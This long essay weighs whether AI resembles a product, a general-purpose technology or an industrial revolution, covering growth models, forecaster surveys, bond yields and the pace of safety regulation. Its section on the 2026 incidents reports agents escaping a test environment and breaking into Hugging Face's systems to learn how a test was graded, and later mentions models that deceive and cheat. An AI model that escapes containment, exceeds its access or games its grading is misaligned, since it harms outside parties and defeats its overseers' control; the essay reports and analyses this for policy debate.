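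They then ran the model forward in two versions. In the first, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In the second, machines across the whole economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

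Jones and Tonetti call even the second path "notably slow". Few others would call it slow, since no large rich economy has ever grown at 10% for long. The path's dates are probably too early, because this version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

Both versions also assume that new ideas get harder to find quite quickly. The equation for ideas has the same form as the earlier one for AI software, and its exponents give an r of only one third. If AI makes discoveries easier to find, growth should be faster than the model predicts.

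The researchers tried three endings for the slower version, in which AI eventually does everything, never does the last few tasks, or comes ever closer to doing everything. Growth explodes in the first and falls to a very low rate in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so statistics could not settle the argument during that time.

### What forecasters expect

Most economists asked to forecast growth predict rates close to those of the recent past. When the Clark Center polled leading economists in 2025, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure how much. Karger and colleagues asked for numerical forecasts in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth in American output for 2045 to 2049.

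| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| If AI progress is rapid, high-end forecast (90th percentile) | 7.0% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The typical forecast in each group was for growth of about 2.5% in the years to 2030. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0%. The difference is half a percentage point, the same amount that the stand-alone product in the earlier example would add.

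In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, while autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average and superforecasters about 13%. Even if it happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%. The scenario describes what AI can do, so respondents could assume that regulation or slow-moving firms would delay its use.

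The experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. Optimists and pessimists about growth could expect equally capable AI and still disagree about bottlenecks and adoption, contrary to the common idea that they disagree because they imagine different technology.

Respondents explained their forecasts by citing historical base rates, adoption lags and the way general-purpose technologies have usually affected the economy, so the forecasts are not independent evidence that AI will change the economy slowly. Someone who doubts that those precedents apply to AI learns little from forecasts that rely on them. The sample is also small, with 69 economists and 52 AI experts from 4,866 invitations, and the survey closed before this year's strongest models came out.

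### What interest rates imply

Bond investors have money at stake, so their behaviour may reveal more than a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue, in the summary by Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either rapid growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then have to offer them a higher return. A simple version is

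r = ρ + m + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of a disaster that makes savings worthless, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The last number, γ, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and economists often set it at 2. A rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would then raise real interest rates by 16 percentage points. Nothing like that has happened.

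Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for smaller movements in American government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

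Good news about AI lowered interest rates, although in theory faster growth should raise them. Taken literally, this result implies that the average release reduced either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either a catastrophe or a world so rich that nobody needs savings.

There are several ways to explain the result without concluding that investors expect AI to disappoint:

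- AI could enrich people who own shares while the households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.
- Wealthy people save a large share of their gains, and their savings could push interest rates down.
- Faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay on Substack, makes this case with an estimate that revenue rises slightly faster than output, so that 10% more output brings in about 10.7% more revenue.

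Greater uncertainty about the future can also lower interest rates by leading people to save more, although Andrews and Farboodi found that this played little part. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren built on an earlier version of their work and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

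Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to it. That seems fair, but the direction of the movement has many possible explanations. The level of interest rates is more informative. Savings gluts and safer government debt seem unlikely to hide an effect of 16 points, so bond investors as a group probably don't expect 10% growth soon. They could easily expect 3% growth, though, and their expectations could be wrong.

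### Why share prices reveal less

A boom in AI shares looks like a bet on rapid growth, but it needn't be one. In the simplest model, a share is worth

P = D / (k − h)

where D is next year's dividend, k is the return investors demand, and h is the growth rate of dividends. If k is 6% and h is 2%, the share is worth 25 times its dividend. Suppose investors come to expect one company's dividends to grow by 3%. The share rises to 33 times its dividend. But if they expect the whole economy to grow by an extra percentage point, interest rates should rise too, by two points if γ is 2. With k at 8% and h at 3%, the share falls to 20 times its dividend.

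High valuations for AI companies alongside ordinary interest rates are therefore consistent with a few firms earning large profits, perhaps at their rivals' expense. This could happen even if AI is only a successful product.

Investment may be a better clue. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that technology companies' huge spending on AI makes sense only if they expect high growth, though with great uncertainty. But a company might also spend heavily because it fears losing its market to a competitor, in which case its spending would be little evidence of growth in the economy as a whole.

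### When the precedent decides the answer

A study of climate change shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. They compared AI that resembles information and communication technology (ICT) with AI that resembles an industrial revolution. The table shows the results for 2100 if governments do little to cut emissions. The last row is the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

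| | No added AI effect | AI like ICT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Annual emissions (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming from AI | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Damage per tonne | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |

In the last row, even the direction of the effect depends on the comparison. AI helps societies adapt to a warmer climate, and with modest growth this benefit outweighs the harm from extra emissions, so the damage per tonne falls. With growth of 4.1%, the harm far outweighs the benefit, and the damage per tonne rises more than eightfold.

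For the ICT case, Ye and colleagues could draw on published estimates, including those by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel. For the other case they found little direct evidence, so they chose values that reproduced the growth of past industrial revolutions. The 4.1% is therefore an assumption about AI, and no one can use the model to check it.

Growth of 4.1% is also only one way to read the precedent. It is 2.3 times the baseline, close to the increase in Britain, where growth in output per person rose from 0.20% a year to 0.48%. Hanson used a different ratio from the same event, the 144-fold jump in growth between his farming and industrial modes, and got an economy that doubles in weeks. Writers who compare AI with the industrial revolution need to specify which feature they expect to recur.

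### When the difference would show

Growth varies from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, each year is independent of the last, and everyone knows the old trend. An extra x points of growth a year would then stand out by two standard errors after about

n = (2 × 1.5 / x)²

years. Half a point takes 36 years to detect, far longer than a ten-year boost lasts. A boost as large as computing's, 0.8 points, takes 14 years, and one as large as electricity's takes five. If growth crept up from 2% to 4% over a century, the change would take about 45 years to stand out. A jump to 10% would be obvious within a year.

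The table counts time from when the gains begin. For a general-purpose technology, that may be after firms have spent years or decades reorganising. The industrial-revolution framing has two rows because its slow and fast versions make very different predictions.

| Framing | Added growth | Time to show in the statistics | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-scale | Up to about 0.5 points a year for ten years, then none | Probably never | Productivity growth stays a point or more above its old trend for well over ten years |
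| General-purpose technology | About 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a decade or more, then fading | 5 to 14 years | Firms that rebuild their work around AI gain no more than firms that simply buy it |
| Industrial revolution, at the historical pace | About 2 points, built up over a century | About 45 years | AI does much of the world's research for decades, but productivity grows no faster |
| Industrial revolution, with AI replacing most labour | From several points to 30 or more | A year or two at most | AI can do most jobs for less than people cost, but ten years later growth is still below 4% |

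## What each framing predicts for the time available to make AI safe

Growth statistics could take years or decades to show which comparison fits AI, and people have to decide on safety rules long before then. How long they can wait depends on when the danger arises. A faulty product does harm after people buy it, and a general-purpose technology does harm as more industries rely on it. But if AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly, the worst danger might come from a system that no customer has used.

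### Learning from accidents

If AI is about as important as the smartphone, courts and regulators can mostly treat it as they treat other products. Someone gets hurt and sues, insurers raise their prices, and the regulator for that industry writes a new rule. Nobody has to predict the harm, but society has to survive the first accidents and work out what caused them.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where the causes of harm are harder to establish. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the accident to the product, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still can't agree how much harm social media does, so social media companies have had less reason to change. Even with cars, it took decades for people to hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

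Liability also works badly for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, although the expected harm is a hundred times as large.

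Dario Amodei thinks that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone won't make AI safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

### How long safety rules took in the past

In 1784 a fever broke out at cotton mills in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the doctors who investigated objected to children working long hours and night shifts. Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802, on a bill from Robert Peel, a mill owner whose business had been involved in the outbreak. The law limited apprentices to 12 hours a day but relied on unpaid local visitors to enforce it. It also did little for children who weren't apprentices, and mill owners hired more of these children as steam power allowed mills to be built in towns. In 1833 Parliament finally paid for inspectors, four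 for the whole country, and banned most textile mills from employing children under nine.

Boiler explosions on American steamboats were killing people by 1816. Congress required inspections in 1838 but set no clear standards for them, and boilers kept exploding. A second law, in 1852, limited steam pressure and required boiler tests and licences for engineers.

Rules for electricity came much sooner. New York's fire insurers published wiring rules in 1881, two years after Cleveland lit a public square with electric arc lamps, and charged less to insure buildings that complied. A national code followed in 1897.

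| | Early harm | First rule | Stronger rule | Years from harm to each rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton mills | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 18 and 49 |
| American steamboats | 1816 | 1838 | 1852 | 22 and 36 |
| American electric wiring | About 1881 | 1881 | 1897 | Under 1 and 16 |

Three cases are too few for an average, and the length of each delay depends on which accident it is measured from. But ignorance clearly wasn't the only obstacle, since doctors had described the problem in the mills almost fifty years before Parliament paid inspectors. Electrical rules came quickly because insurers lost money in every fire and could act without waiting for a legislature. Insurers could do the same for AI mistakes that are common enough to price, such as a chatbot misquoting a refund policy, but they have no claims history for a catastrophe that has never happened.

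Society could also survive these delays because each boiler explosion killed only people on or near one boat. Engineers and lawmakers could learn from one disaster after another, though people kept dying while they did.

### Risk at the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will leave a similar amount of time to learn, because most of its risks arise when people deploy it. For example, flawed medical software can't harm a hospital's patients until the hospital uses it to make decisions.

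The adoption curve gives a rough estimate of the time this allows. Suppose a problem comes to light when 1% of eventual users have adopted a technology, and regulators want a rule in place before adoption reaches 10%. On a logistic curve, they have 2.4/k years. That is about 15 years for electric motors in American factories (k = 0.155) and just under 5 at the recent pace of AI adoption by American firms (k = 0.5). A rule that took 16 years, like the national electrical code, would have been roughly on time for electric motors but more than a decade late for AI. Governments would therefore have to act faster than in the past even if AI is only a general-purpose technology.

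Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the source. They want most defences outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, but an email filter can detect a suspicious link, and a browser can block the fake website. They also recommend early-warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

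Misuse, however, doesn't follow the adoption curve. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. Their case for resilience to misuse depends on whether new tools help defenders more than attackers. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. But for a while during the transition, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

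Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with ordinary mistakes, but it also gives attackers a head start. A hospital may need years to buy, test and install better defences, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the most advanced ones. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

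The buffer is temporary because matching an existing capability gets cheaper every year. If a training run costs $100 million and better methods cut the cost threefold a year, the same result costs about $1.2 million four years later. A law that covered only runs above $100 million would still apply to the newest models, but not to cheaper ones that match an older, still dangerous model. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

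Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced models. They don't base this on a particular measurement, but even a gap of a year or two would be short compared with the delays in the table.

Suppose researchers foresee a dangerous capability six months before a leading model has it, and a model that anyone can download matches the leading model four months after that. Defenders then have ten months to prepare before the capability is widely available. If power companies need two years to replace vulnerable equipment, they will finish 14 months late. Delaying the downloadable model by a year would reduce that to two months, and forecasting the capability earlier could make up the rest.

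Toner favours both methods but thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would be invasive and wouldn't work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner acknowledges that her approach has limits. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of dealing with criminals who have new tools but no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

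### Danger before release

If AI changed society at the pace of the British industrial revolution, governments would have generations to respond. They would have little time only if AI sped up its own development enough to make the change much faster.

In the earlier model's two cases where AI does all the research, the time available to respond depends heavily on r. With r at 1.5, the first five doublings of software take 3.6 years and the next five take only 1.5. A regulator who noticed a problem after the fifth doubling and took two years to write a rule would finish after the tenth. With r at 0.5, the second five doublings take about 17 years, so the same regulator would finish about 15 years before the tenth.

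A very capable system could also be dangerous before its developer sells it. Slow adoption by customers would then offer no protection, and the outcome could be settled before the public saw any effects. The people able to respond in time would mostly be the developer's own staff and any outsiders with access to its work.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that events would go this way. They argue that people won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its developers would soon take it back for more work. Catastrophic misalignment is when an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. But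 their argument assumes that people decide when a system gets access to the outside world.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 that assumption failed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test was graded. OpenAI traced the activity to a research model that it was still training and didn't intend to release. In its first account, reported by KQED, OpenAI had blamed a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. A day before that account, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its isolated test environment.

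The damage was minor, and nobody was hurt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

These incidents contradict the claim in AI as Normal Technology's 2025 guide that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The model mainly responsible for a real attack on an outside company wasn't a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that giving agents tools and a task is a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory. Even under that definition, laws that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover the danger. Lawfare similarly criticizes rules that focus on deployment, because some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies use internally.

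Kapoor and Narayanan replied in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They largely side with the security specialists who blame OpenAI for inadequate precautions, and say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

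The reply is persuasive about July, because a company can isolate a test properly without a new science of machine motives. But Kapoor and Narayanan have become less confident about what comes next. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that keeping AI under control without perfecting its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and required no scientific breakthroughs. They now say that control isn't a solved problem, and that it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in better methods and use them.

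Writing in September 2026, Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a worry rather than a calculated forecast. The small attack shows that a system can do harm outside the laboratory without going through the usual stages of adoption, but one attack can't show how quickly the danger will grow.

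### When the new laws take effect

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of products with their own safety rules, such as machinery. American states have moved faster. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, within a year of its introduction, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

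These laws are early compared with the regulation of electricity. The first of the postponed European duties will start five years after ChatGPT's launch, while the national electrical code came 18 years after Cleveland's lamps. But if Amodei's fear is justified, the European duties will start too late, because the period he warned about ends in September 2027.

The laws' scope matters as much as their start dates. A rule about screening job applicants would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even if it had been in force in July. California's law is a better fit because it also covers some risks from models that companies use only internally.

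Amodei has long complained that political institutions move too slowly for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his proposal that AI companies agree on standards voluntarily while legislators work on the laws.

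### Resilience or pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, and Amodei made a similar case in September. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as staff, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

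Amodei says that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use the extra time to study these behaviours.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds a proposal for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He runs one of the leading AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in how the limits work.

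Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but worries about enforcement. He thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He also says AI companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these depend on a single barrier that one stolen model or cheaper training method could break. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so one failure does less damage. But it requires work from many more people. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies have to improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government isn't known for doing this well, which is one reason orders to a few AI companies look tempting.

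The two policies suit different problems. An extra year or two could be very useful to safety researchers who can study a new model every few months, but much less useful to the European Union, which took more than three years to turn its proposal into law. Better protection for hospitals would limit the damage from many kinds of attack, but it wouldn't show whether a laboratory's next model was safe to train. The two sides have also moved closer since the incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that standards for how AI companies organise themselves should be "a key way to pace the frontier".

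### The cost of acting on the wrong comparison

If governments slow AI down and it turns out to be an ordinary general-purpose technology, people wait longer for its benefits. Suppose AI would eventually raise world output by 5%, and the whole process starts a year late. Ignoring ordinary growth, the total loss is 5% of one year's output, or roughly $6 trillion. Some people would also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure in time. The loss would be smaller if only the newest models were delayed, because people would keep adopting existing ones.

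A year's delay is worth that price if

q × L > 0.05

where q is the reduction in the chance of a disaster and L is the cost of the disaster in years of world output. If the disaster would cost ten years of output, the delay has to reduce its probability by more than half a percentage point. If it would cost $500 billion, about 0.4% of a year's output, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to prevent the disaster. The internet attack that Amodei describes would therefore not justify a full year's delay by itself. His case depends on the worse disasters that he expects could follow as AI becomes more powerful.

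Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because nobody has a sound way to estimate q. There is no set of similar past events to base an estimate on, and experts' guesses differ by factors of ten or more. That is a good reason not to trust any particular answer, but governments still have to choose what to do, and even a choice to do nothing relies on a guess about q.

Restrictions can do harm beyond reducing output. They can leave a few companies with great power and keep good tools from defenders. The American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. After court rulings and a change of policy removed the restrictions, encryption made online banking and shopping possible. Terrorist attacks with dynamite helped the FBI gain lasting surveillance powers, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency controls on AI would become permanent too.

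The opposite mistake is to rely on gradual adjustment when AI is improving much faster than institutions can respond. Defences might then come too late to prevent damage, and a large enough disaster would leave no chance to learn from it. Some decisions would also be irreversible. For example, a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that protecting against one danger can increase another. Freely available models prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but could make a dangerously capable system harder to contain. They recommend promoting such models cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That works for models whose dangers are limited or well understood. If a model has a new and dangerous capability, it is better to delay its open release, as Toner suggests, because the developer can still release it later.

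Transparency, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers make sense under all three comparisons, and people on both sides support them. These measures would impose little burden if AI proves to be an ordinary technology, and they would give earlier warning if it doesn't. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that the American federal government had taken no concrete action even on these measures.
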